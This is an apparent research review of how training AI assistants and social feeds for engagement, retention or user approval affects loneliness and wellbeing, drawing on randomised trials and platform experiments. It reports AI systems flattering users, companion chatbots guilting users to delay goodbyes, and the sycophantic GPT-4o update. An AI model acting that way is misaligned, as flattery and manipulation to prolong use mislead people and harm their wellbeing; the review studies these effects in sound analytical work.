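Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional health and social health, and measured differences in standard deviations. A difference of 0.10 standard deviations is small, enough to move an average person past about 4% of the population.

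The estimated difference in emotional health between people who used the warm and reserved versions was 0.00. The data were compatible with differences from −0.05 to +0.05, which rules out all but a tiny effect over four weeks. The difference in social health was 0.04 and could have been due to chance. The topic mattered slightly more, as people who spent the month discussing their own concerns ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy.

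These comparisons show that warmth brought no benefit, but they can't show whether talking to an AI did, because everyone in the trial talked to one. To examine that, Kirk and colleagues used a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation and answered questions again about a month later. People who had debated policy every weekday finished with better emotional health than this group, by 0.09 standard deviations, while those who had discussed personal matters finished about the same. The researchers suggest that personal conversations may have taken time from more beneficial activities rather than harmed people directly.

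However, comparing the two studies can only suggest an explanation. People were not randomly assigned to them, so those who signed up for 21 sessions may differ from those who signed up for one. A month of regular paid activity might also do people good whatever it involves.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had participants talk to an AI for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships. Participants reported following the AI's advice, but it had no lasting benefit for their wellbeing. A company that judged its assistant by how often users followed its advice would therefore have counted these conversations as successes.

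In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT that varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot and what kinds of conversation they had. *OpenAI MIT research collaboration*, MIT Media Lab's summary of the trial and a related analysis of ChatGPT use, reports that both the model's and the user's behaviour can influence social and emotional outcomes. Trial participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier and socialised less, but they chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more.

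### Repetition and memory

Long-horizon assistants often remember their users, but Kirk and colleagues found little sign that memory strengthens these effects. They gave half the participants a model that received summaries of their past conversations. On a scale of 0 to 100, these participants scored how well the model seemed to remember them at 84, compared with 33 in the other half. Memory made the model seem slightly more like a friend, but it made no clear difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the model, or to their emotional or social health.

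Warmth may partly have passed for memory. Among people whose model remembered nothing, the warm versions still seemed more personalised, by 13 points.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a five-day trial focused on personalisation. The 992 participants talked to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's model received summaries of their conversations from previous days. A second group's model received a profile based on a long survey of the person's circumstances, hobbies and psychological traits, so it could tailor its answers from the first day. The rest used a model that had no personal information about them.

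How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. Personalisation had more specific effects on how people shared information and responded to advice, and these effects differed between the survey and memory versions. Akbulut and colleagues also found that asking an AI for advice can affect how willing people say they are to ask other people for it.

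The analysis covers 4,960 conversations, exactly five for each participant, so the results describe people who were willing to finish the week. Anyone who disliked the conversations could have dropped out. Five days also gives an assistant little to remember. People might become much more attached to one that remembered a divorce, a change of career and three years of worries than these trials could detect. But the trials do show that people can become attached to an assistant that keeps no memory from one day to the next, so turning memory off would not prevent attachment.

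### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked established users' access to AI assistants to study how the assistants had already changed their lives. Trials that give people an assistant can't easily show this. They recruited 625 Americans who had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for 14 days in one randomly chosen group and for one day in the other.

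About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mostly for productivity rather than companionship. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for two weeks. They interacted with more people in person and felt better supported. In daily reports, the gap between the groups in number of interactions and time spent socialising also grew. The hours they worked did not clearly change, although they may have got less done. Their mood and broader psychological wellbeing did not improve.

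Zhao and colleagues think that AI displaces human contact by answering questions people would otherwise have asked each other. When participants described their social lives at the end of the study, some said they had asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues. Only 7.7% of the responses explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI, while 18.8% mentioned seeking more interaction of some kind. About 42% reported better social interactions and another 42% little or no change. A statistical analysis suggested that extra time with people, and greater satisfaction with that time, might explain part of the fall in loneliness. The researchers planned this analysis as exploratory, and they did not randomly assign participants to socialise more.

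Two weeks after the block ended, loneliness was still lower in the group that had stopped for longer, now by 0.16 standard deviations. People in this group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, each by 0.18 standard deviations. Neither of these two differences had been clear when the block ended. The delay in feeling more competent is odd, because people had gone back to AI by then. They may have needed time to notice what they could do without it, or the later result may be partly due to chance or to who answered the last survey, which only 442 of the original 625 people completed.

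The treatment group reported using AI less than the control group did, as one would expect if a habit had weakened. Records from participants who shared their ChatGPT data also showed lower use, but the difference from the control group was not statistically clear. Similarly, the phone users whom Allcott and colleagues had paid to cut down kept using their apps less after the payments stopped.

### Selection and expectancy

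Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who depended on it for their job, or could not face two weeks without it, had good reason to decline, so the results may not hold for the users to whom an assistant matters most. Those users might gain more human contact by stopping, but also lose more help.

More people also dropped out of the one-day group. About 26% missed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 14% of the two-week group, probably because they had only $5.71 at stake for complying, while the others had $80. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would make two weeks without AI look better than it was. The researchers tried to correct for this and got similar results, but such corrections only work if the study measured whatever made people leave.

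Expectancy effects are harder to rule out. Participants knew they had given up AI for two weeks, and those who suspected that technology isolates people might have called friends, or reported feeling less lonely, because they expected to feel less lonely. Having the control group give up AI for one day was a sensible precaution, since everyone then gave something up, but two weeks is a much bigger sacrifice. But people who expected to feel better would probably have reported better moods too, and the two-week group did not. Expectancy would also have to account for why loneliness fell further among people who had held their ChatGPT accounts for longer, but not among those who used it for more time each day.

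The size of the effect is uncertain too. Based on the published estimate and p-value, loneliness could plausibly have fallen by 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, so another trial of the same size could easily miss one this small.

### The appeal of other people

An assistant might make conversations with other people less satisfying, as well as replacing some of them. The simple model of adaptation predicts this drop in satisfaction if people judge friends and assistants by the same standard.

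*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the effect in its title can happen. This is consistent with people judging friends and assistants by the same standard, since a friend who disagrees, gets tired or wants to talk about their own day may compare badly with an assistant that flatters. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who stopped using AI became 0.14 standard deviations more satisfied with their social interactions, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

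Longer studies have concentrated on AI companions, where displacement of human contact seems most likely. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI companions*, found that sustained companionship with an AI predicted lower wellbeing, and that reduced contact with people accounted for at least part of the association. But the reduced contact could have come first, since a man who loses touch with his friends may both become unhappy and start talking to a companion app every night.

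Folk and Dunn (2026) address that problem in *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?* Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers check whether use predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later use. This is better than a single survey, but it can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same months, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city.

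### Six months of ordinary use

Most people don't use an assistant as a companion or because a researcher asked them to. For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users of its assistant, Claude, in March and 624 of them again in September, then matched their answers to records of their use. The survey asked about satisfaction with life, relationships, self-knowledge and capability, meaning how able people felt.

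On Claude's main chat service, the amount of use was almost unrelated to any of these, whether measured by minutes, active days, number of conversations or time since joining. This held even among the heaviest users. Heavier users of Anthropic's coding tool, however, reported slightly higher life satisfaction and capability.

Whether people used AI deliberately or out of habit was more informative about their wellbeing. Deliberate use had a correlation of 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Even the strongest correlation leaves about 87% of the variation in self-knowledge unexplained. Most participants called their use a deliberate choice, but 38% said they sometimes turned to AI out of habit.

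The contrast between deliberate use and time spent may be partly an artefact of how they were measured. Participants rated both their own wellbeing and how deliberate they were, so people who see themselves generously would score high on both. Anthropic took the time spent from its records, which don't have this bias. Deliberate use could therefore look more important than time even if neither affected anyone's life. People whose lives are going well may also find it easier to use AI deliberately.

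Average life satisfaction barely changed over the six months, but self-rated capability fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. A quarter of this age group also said that AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. But people who had increased their use of Claude did not account for the decline, and many young people start a course or a new job in September, which might make them feel less able. Without a comparison group of people who didn't use AI, Anthropic could not separate the effect of AI from that of starting a course or job. Its survey also could not show whether anyone's skills had actually declined.

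Faisal (2026) reports criticism from outside experts in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, objected that Anthropic had written its own questions when it could easily have used validated ones, and doubted that the sample could represent users in general. Only 28% of the people surveyed in March answered again in September. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the company's conflict of interest but thought the findings matched his own observation that what people do with AI seems to matter more than how long they spend on it.

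Other evidence on the amount of use is mixed. Heavier users were lonelier in the MIT and OpenAI trial, and Faisal mentions a Harvard-led study in which people who used AI daily were 30% more likely to have moderate depression. But in Zhao and colleagues' trial, the time people usually spent on AI each day did not predict how much their loneliness fell when they went without it.

These findings could all be right if time spent with an assistant is a poor measure of what it replaces. Someone might spend three hours with a coding assistant without missing a conversation they would otherwise have had. Someone else might ask it four quick questions that they used to ask a colleague. The second person might be the one who becomes lonelier, despite barely showing up in a company's usage data.

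### Design, duration and size of effect

The table sets out the main results. Points are on scales from 0 to 100, and SD stands for standard deviations.

| Study | Design | Duration | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Randomised: warm or reserved model | Four weeks | Advantage of warm model in engagingness | Fell from 11 points to 4 |
| | | | Sadness when conversations end | 6 points higher with warm model |
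| | | | Intention to seek AI companionship | 6 points higher with warm model |
| | | | Emotional health | No difference (0.00 SD) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Randomised: 14 days or one day without AI | Two weeks, then a follow-up two weeks later | Loneliness | 0.10 SD lower, then 0.16 SD lower |
| | | | Mood | No clear change |
| | | | Competence and autonomy | 0.18 SD higher, at follow-up only |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Randomised: two kinds of personalisation or none | Five days | Closeness to the model | Changed more with repeated use than with personalisation |
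| Luettgau and colleagues | Randomised: personal advice from AI | One conversation and a later survey | Wellbeing | No lasting benefit |
| MIT and OpenAI | Randomised: form and topic of conversation; amount of use not randomised | Four weeks | Loneliness | Higher among heavier users |
| Anthropic | Surveys and usage records, not randomised | Six months | Self-rated capability | Fell by 0.09 on a five-point scale |
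| | | | Link between deliberate use and wellbeing | Correlations of 0.17 to 0.36 |

None of the trials here randomly assigned people to assistants trained for different targets and followed them for a year. Kirk and colleagues came closest, but they varied one trait for a month, whereas a model trained for approval or engagement would differ in many traits from models trained for other targets.

A year-long trial comparing assistants trained for engagement, approval, reflective endorsement and capability would need about 1,570 people in each group at the end, or about 6,300 in total. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between any two groups, using a simple comparison of final scores. If only 28% of participants stayed to the end, as in Anthropic's surveys, the trial would have to start with more than 22,000.

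## Engagement and retention as targets

A year-long trial of differently trained assistants would need thousands of people. Social media companies can run experiments on that scale because they control what millions of users see, and some of their tests have lasted for years. Their results are about feeds rather than conversations, but they are the best evidence on what happens when a company optimises for engagement or retention.

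### Ranking by predicted engagement

When someone opens a feed, the recommender starts with a large pool of posts. For each post, it estimates how likely this user is to click on it, how likely they are to comment, and how long they will look at it. It multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. A simple formula might be

score = P(click) + 5 × P(comment) + 0.1 × expected minutes of viewing

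Suppose the recommender estimates that a friend's holiday photo has a 30% chance of a click, a 2% chance of a comment and half a minute of viewing. If a click is worth 1 point, a comment 5 and a minute of viewing 0.1, the photo scores 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.45. An angry political post with a 20% chance of a click, a 10% chance of a comment and a minute of viewing scores 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.80. The recommender shows the political post first, mainly because people are more likely to argue in its comments.

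In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. In the example, that change would cut the political post's score to 0.30 and put the photo on top. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes this change and many others. The paper grew out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms and several research institutions. It combines what they said with published studies and leaked company documents.

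Cunningham and colleagues point out that "maximising" something can refer to several decisions. A company may set a goal for daily active users, judge a team's work over 6 to 12 months, decide whether to launch a feature after a test of one or two weeks, and rank posts by predicted clicks. It can therefore care most about retention while its software ranks posts for engagement. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham writes that company leaders would generally give up a lot of engagement for a small gain in retention, although individual teams often have engagement targets.

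Ranking posts directly by their effect on retention is difficult because, as *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) explains, retention is delayed feedback that results from many interactions. If someone sees 200 posts on Monday and comes back on Tuesday, it is hard to tell which posts led to the return. Companies therefore look for quicker signals that predict a return. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Pinterest has used records of what people revisit, and *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that this improved long-term retention in an experiment on 24 million users.

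### A user of two minds

A company that wants to make its users happy can still misjudge what they want if it relies on their behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping somebody would move them.

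Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a deliberate side. The deliberate side decides whether to visit the platform and gets value v from each item for as long as it stays interested. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. Viewing an item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. The impulsive side cares only about the current item. With probability p, an item appeals to it so strongly that the user goes straight on to the next, whether or not the deliberate side has had enough. On average, a visit gives

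items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

considered benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, the deliberate side stays interested for ten items on average and gains one point from each. The impulsive side drives any further consumption, which loses one point per item.

| Probability of an impulsive next item (p) | Items viewed | Considered benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
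| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As the content becomes harder to put down, sessions nearly double in length while the user loses most of the benefit. At p = 0.92, a visit would do more harm than good, so the user stays away. A company that tracked only session length would see its metric improve steadily until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the user's benefit is always exactly zero when sessions are longest, which here is at 20 items.

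Longer sessions can also be a good sign. Suppose more compelling content is also more valuable, so that v is 2 + p. The user's benefit then peaks at 14.7, when p is about 0.68 and sessions last 12 items, compared with a benefit of 10 from 10 items when p is 0. As p rises above 0.68, sessions keep getting longer but the benefit shrinks. The longest sessions run to almost 30 items and again give the user no benefit. The company can't tell from session length alone whether its latest change helped the user.

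Retention would be a little more informative, because the user stops coming once the benefit of a visit falls below zero. But the user comes back whether the benefit is 1 or 10. A company that maximised visits would therefore have a reason to keep this user's benefit from falling below zero, but no reason to raise it further. In a real population, some people would be closer to leaving than others, so a better product would keep more of them.

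Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate side's preferences as the user's real ones, which not everyone would accept. They also assume that the user can predict how much a typical visit will be worth, and they leave out habit. If past use made the next visit harder to resist, people might keep returning even when doing so left them worse off.

### What the platforms' experiments found

Several platforms have tested the effect of engagement ranking by giving a random group of users a roughly chronological feed. In a 2018 test on Facebook, time spent had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling. A similar change in 2020 cut average time spent over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter put some users on a chronological feed in 2016 and kept them there, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

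Cunningham and colleagues conclude that engagement ranking also raises retention, and that the effect lasts for months or years. The published figures mostly measure time spent, so the evidence on retention relies more on what companies told the workshop. The experiments compared chronological feeds with the platforms' ordinary feeds, which used many signals besides predicted engagement, so they don't isolate the effect of engagement ranking.

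Those other signals matter because the most engaging posts are often low quality. An internal Facebook analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality by the company's own standards. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they dislike them. Yet the chronological feeds of 2020 contained a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources, up by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the ordinary feeds had been filtering out some of these posts.

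A quality signal scores a post regardless of who sees it, for example by estimating whether its headline is clickbait. Facebook removed several of these signals for a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts and was more active by most measures. After two years, it was less active than everyone else. YouTube observed a similar reversal when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than the comparison group's.

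A company that ran either test for the usual one or two weeks would probably have chosen the worse feed. The problem is harder for AI developers because they now replace their models every few months, so few versions of an assistant are in use long enough for a two-year effect to appear.

Platforms also ask users about particular posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. Few people see any one question, so the company trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a weak correlation, about 0.2, with people's real answers. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was linked to long-term retention, but in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

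### Measuring what users learn

Google studied what advertisers call ad blindness, in which people who see too many poor adverts stop looking at them. A simple comparison can't measure this effect. If one group sees more adverts than another for three months, any difference in clicking reflects both the extra adverts on the page today and what people have learned about adverts since the test began.

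*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated what users learned over time from their immediate response to a page. During the test, one group saw an experimental page and the other saw the usual one. Both groups then saw the same page, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what they had learned earlier. To measure learning before the test ended, Google also showed the experimental page to a new set of ordinary users each day, for that day only. These users saw the same adverts as the long-term group but had no history with them, so the difference in clicking between the two groups showed what the long-term group had learned so far.

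In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that people's willingness to click on adverts changed depending on the quality of the adverts they had already seen or clicked. It moved quickly at first and then settled at a new level, much as the reference level does in the simple model of adaptation. Google cut the number of adverts in its mobile search results by about half over two years, and the researchers say this was good for both users and the business.

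The same design would work for assistants. A developer could recruit newcomers and people who had used a very warm assistant for six months, give both groups the same version for a day, and compare their ratings. Lower ratings from the long-term users would be evidence that they had adapted. The comparison would be misleading if dissatisfied people had already left the long-term group.

Facebook learned a similar lesson from an experiment in which some users received only a few, highly relevant notifications. The company's data scientists, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), say that use of Facebook fell at first, but slowly recovered over the year-long test and finally rose above its original level. They also report greater satisfaction. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that sends fewer and more varied notifications,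 and reports that people click on a larger share of them.

### Asking people whether they will come back

In late 2024, researchers at Meta began asking users, right after they watched a video, how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Retentive Relevance*). They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. They asked other users whether the video had been worth their time or had matched their interests.

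They then tried to predict who would return the next day. A model that used people's past behaviour and background was right 78% of the time. Adding their answers to the question about returning raised this to 83%. Adding their answers to the other two questions made no clear difference.

To use the answers in ranking, the researchers trained a model to predict how each person would answer about each video. Videos with a predicted chance above 0.76 of a "likely" or "very likely" answer got a fixed boost. Those below 0.38 lost points, and the lower the prediction, the more they lost. Over 14 days, visits per user rose by 0.03%, or about one extra visit in every 3,300, which was only just distinguishable from zero. There was much clearer evidence of a fall in complaints, with reports of bad content down by about 1.4% and "not interested" clicks down by 2.6%.

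The experiment shows that a company can increase visits slightly while showing people less of what annoys them. It can't show whether the change helped anyone over a year. Bakhshi and colleagues describe the result more cautiously in the 2026 conference proceedings version, where they write of "short-horizon retention outcomes".

The question about time well spent failed to predict return visits, which is just as important. A company that chose its survey questions on that basis would have dropped this one, although it comes closer to measuring whether the video benefited the user. The company would count a user who fully expects to return tomorrow, but wishes they wouldn't, as a success.

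### Why people return to what they might do better without

Retention is a less short-sighted target than engagement because it penalises clickbait, excessive notifications and other things that eventually drive people away. But it also rewards products that people keep using out of habit, because stopping is uncomfortable or because they lack alternatives. Researchers have paid people to stay away from products to find out how far return visits reflect benefit.

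Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 American midterm elections for *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They asked how much each person would have to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks. They then paid a random group of the 61% who would accept less than $102 to do it. This freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family.

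In an experiment, people who gave up Facebook improved by 0.09 standard deviations on a wellbeing index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. About 80% of them agreed that the break had been good for them. Several weeks after the experiment, they reported using the mobile app 22% less than the comparison group. This suggests that the break had weakened a habit or that they had learned they could enjoy life without Facebook.

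Most people who gave up Facebook for the study did go back to it. At the start, the median user wanted $100 to give it up for four weeks. After four weeks without it, people lowered their price for another four weeks by at most 14%. They may have valued things that questions about mood leave out, since their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 standard deviations while they were away. The researchers do not decide whether the price or the wellbeing score better measures how much Facebook benefits people.

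A much larger experiment before the 2020 election found a smaller effect. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid some to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest for one. Among Facebook users, emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations more in the six-week group than in the one-week group. The Instagram estimate was 0.041, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

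For comparison, an average psychological treatment improves emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiments therefore mainly compare using these platforms with using other apps. Both experiments took place just before elections and included only people willing to give up a platform for the money offered.

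These effects show that millions of people can return every day to something that, on average, slightly worsens their mood. They are too small to suggest that social media makes most of its users miserable.

People also return to a platform because others use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. The usual way to value a platform is to ask how much money someone would need to leave it while others stay. By that measure, both platforms benefited their users. Once the researchers also counted the harm of being left out, both made students worse off, and many active users would have preferred that the platform did not exist.

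In the 2023 version of the paper, the average student wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while others stayed. They would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Retention reflects only the first preference, because students decide each day whether to open the app when their friends are already using it. Similarly, a student might wish that nobody on the course used AI assistants to write essays, yet keep using one because the others do.

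Retention can improve because a user's alternatives get worse. When p is 0.92, the two-sided user's average visit would last 21.5 items. The deliberate side would get 20 points of value from the visit but give up 21.5 points by not doing something else, so the user stays away. Now suppose the user loses touch with some friends and the alternatives are worth only half as much. The same visit now means giving up only 10.75 points, so the user starts coming back. The product hasn't changed, and if it helped cause the loss of contact, the company has benefited from harming the user.

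An assistant's memory also makes people less likely to leave. Someone who switches after two years loses what the old assistant knew about their job, health and family. Users may stay because those memories make the help better or because starting again would be tedious, and a count of visits would be the same in either case.

### Chatbots tuned for engagement

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes an early chatbot tuned directly for engagement, from Chai Research, which runs a companion app. The researchers trained a reward model on signs of interest in the app's own conversations, such as whether the user carried on. The chatbot then wrote several replies and sent the one the model scored highest. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%.

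Conversation length and retention rose together, so a company that watched retention for signs of harm would have seen none. The researchers reasonably treated longer conversations as evidence that people found the chatbot more engaging, but they did not measure whether those people were better off.

Engagement can increase for reasons other than enjoyment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot responded with a tactic that might delay the user, such as making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with American adults, these tactics led people to engage up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye, out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

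The same tactics made people more likely to say they would abandon the app. A chatbot trained for conversation length would learn to use them, whereas one trained for retention over several months might learn to avoid the most irritating ones. Neither target would discourage a subtle tactic that people enjoyed or didn't notice.

OpenAI has publicly rejected time spent as a goal. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it still pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

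The reasoning OpenAI applies to time also applies to visits. The woman who talked to an assistant every night about her relationship might have needed it far less often if it had helped her talk to her partner. It would then have lost a daily user, even if she still came back every month for something else. A monthly measure would therefore penalise good help less than a daily one would.

Growth in use remained important to OpenAI. On the day the company published its statement, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announcing that ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley warned staff in October that the company faced severe competitive pressure and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That goal gives engineers a reason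 to prefer whichever version of the model brings people back most often, though it does not show that they trained the model on visits.

### The case for return visits

The best defence of retention as a target is that it is hard to sustain by misleading people. A misleading headline can get a click from someone who regrets it seconds later, but a product that gets a hundred visits has to keep attracting people who remember the earlier ones. Retention also relies on each person's own judgment, so a company doesn't have to decide what is good for its users. If someone pays for an assistant every month and could easily switch to a rival, that is fairly strong evidence that they value it.

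The platforms' experiments support part of this defence. Better videos, fewer adverts and fewer notifications looked harmful or risky to the business in the short run but benefited it later. In each case, the company served users better by waiting longer to judge the result. A developer who tested an assistant for a year instead of two weeks might discover that flattery eventually drives people away. The sycophantic version of ChatGPT brought more people back each day in OpenAI's test, but nobody knows whether it would still have done so a year later.

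Measuring over a longer period can't remove every difference between what brings people back and what is good for them. Cunningham reports that hate speech and partisan content, unlike clickbait, often raise retention. Users also tend to express fairly positive attitudes towards such content when platforms ask about it, so a better survey might not remove the difference either.

Changes to ranking have also had little measurable effect on people's lives. Cunningham and colleagues report that these changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after changing its feed to favour "meaningful social interaction" and found no difference in general wellbeing from a group that had kept the old ranking for six months. Such experiments could miss effects on whole communities or on a vulnerable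 minority. Still, if retention closely tracked how well people's lives were going, changes that raised it should have improved wellbeing more visibly.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) argues that platforms need data other than engagement, such as surveys, to learn what people value in the long term. An assistant's developer could start by asking people who stopped using it why they left. Complaints that it was unreliable or tiresome would reveal a fault, but if people left because they had solved the problem they came with, the drop in visits would be a success.

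## Users' approval ratings as a target

A user who gets the right answer in two minutes and closes the app adds little to time spent or to visits, but can still give a thumbs-up. This rating is an explicit judgment, so the developer has less to infer from behaviour. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that ratings come from the product's own users, whose priorities may differ from those of the people developers pay to compare responses using written guidelines.

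Users can judge only what they know when they give the rating. If an assistant drafts a difficult message to a user's sister, the user rates it before the sister replies. Most responses get no rating. At Meta, users gave a heart-shaped "love" reaction to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, often to end a conversation on a warm note.

### A month of reassurance

Suppose the woman with the troubled relationship asks an assistant every night whether her partner still loves her. The assistant could comfort her by saying he is probably just tired from work. Or it could say honestly that what she describes is worrying, that it has heard only her side, and that she needs to ask him. Suppose she would give a thumbs-up to 80% of comforting replies and 40% of honest ones, and that an honest reply would lead her to talk to him the next day and stop asking the assistant.

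| What the assistant does | Conversations | Expected thumbs-ups | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts her for 30 nights | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Comforts her for 29 nights, then is honest | 30 | 23.6 | 79% |
| Is honest on the first night | 1 | 0.4 | 40% |

Honesty on the first night gets the lowest total and average rating, although it saves her a month of uncertainty. A developer who searched the records for a bad response might not find one. Perhaps her partner really was tired on the third night, and comfort was a reasonable reply. Thirty such replies delay the conversation she needs, but she rates them one at a time unless somebody later asks her to rate them together.

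Her approval of comforting replies might fall as she got used to them, as approval of the friendly model did in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial. But it would have to fall below 40% before the honest reply looked better.

### The GPT-4o update

Companies combine ratings with other training signals that can favour the honest reply. That balance failed in April 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

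OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including the added signal from users' ratings and changes involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.7 and a comforting one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.8. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.67 to 0.62. If they make up 30%, the comforting reply scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.61. The order switches at 20%, so two modest changes that each look harmless could together reverse the result.

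OpenAI's standard test results mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It has since promised to add such tests, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users in an A/B test like the new version. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI also promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Giving weight to long-term satisfaction should catch advice that people come to regret, but it could still miss slow changes in their expectations.

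### Training on hearts

Meta deliberately trained a chatbot on users' reactions and measured the side effects. Han and colleagues collected a million of the chatbot's messages, chosen so that 10% had received a love reaction, and trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one. They then trained three versions of Llama, Meta's language model, with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on predicted love reactions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

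| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and its safety score fell somewhat. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users have few ways to check an answer. The reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for refusing requests it should have refused.

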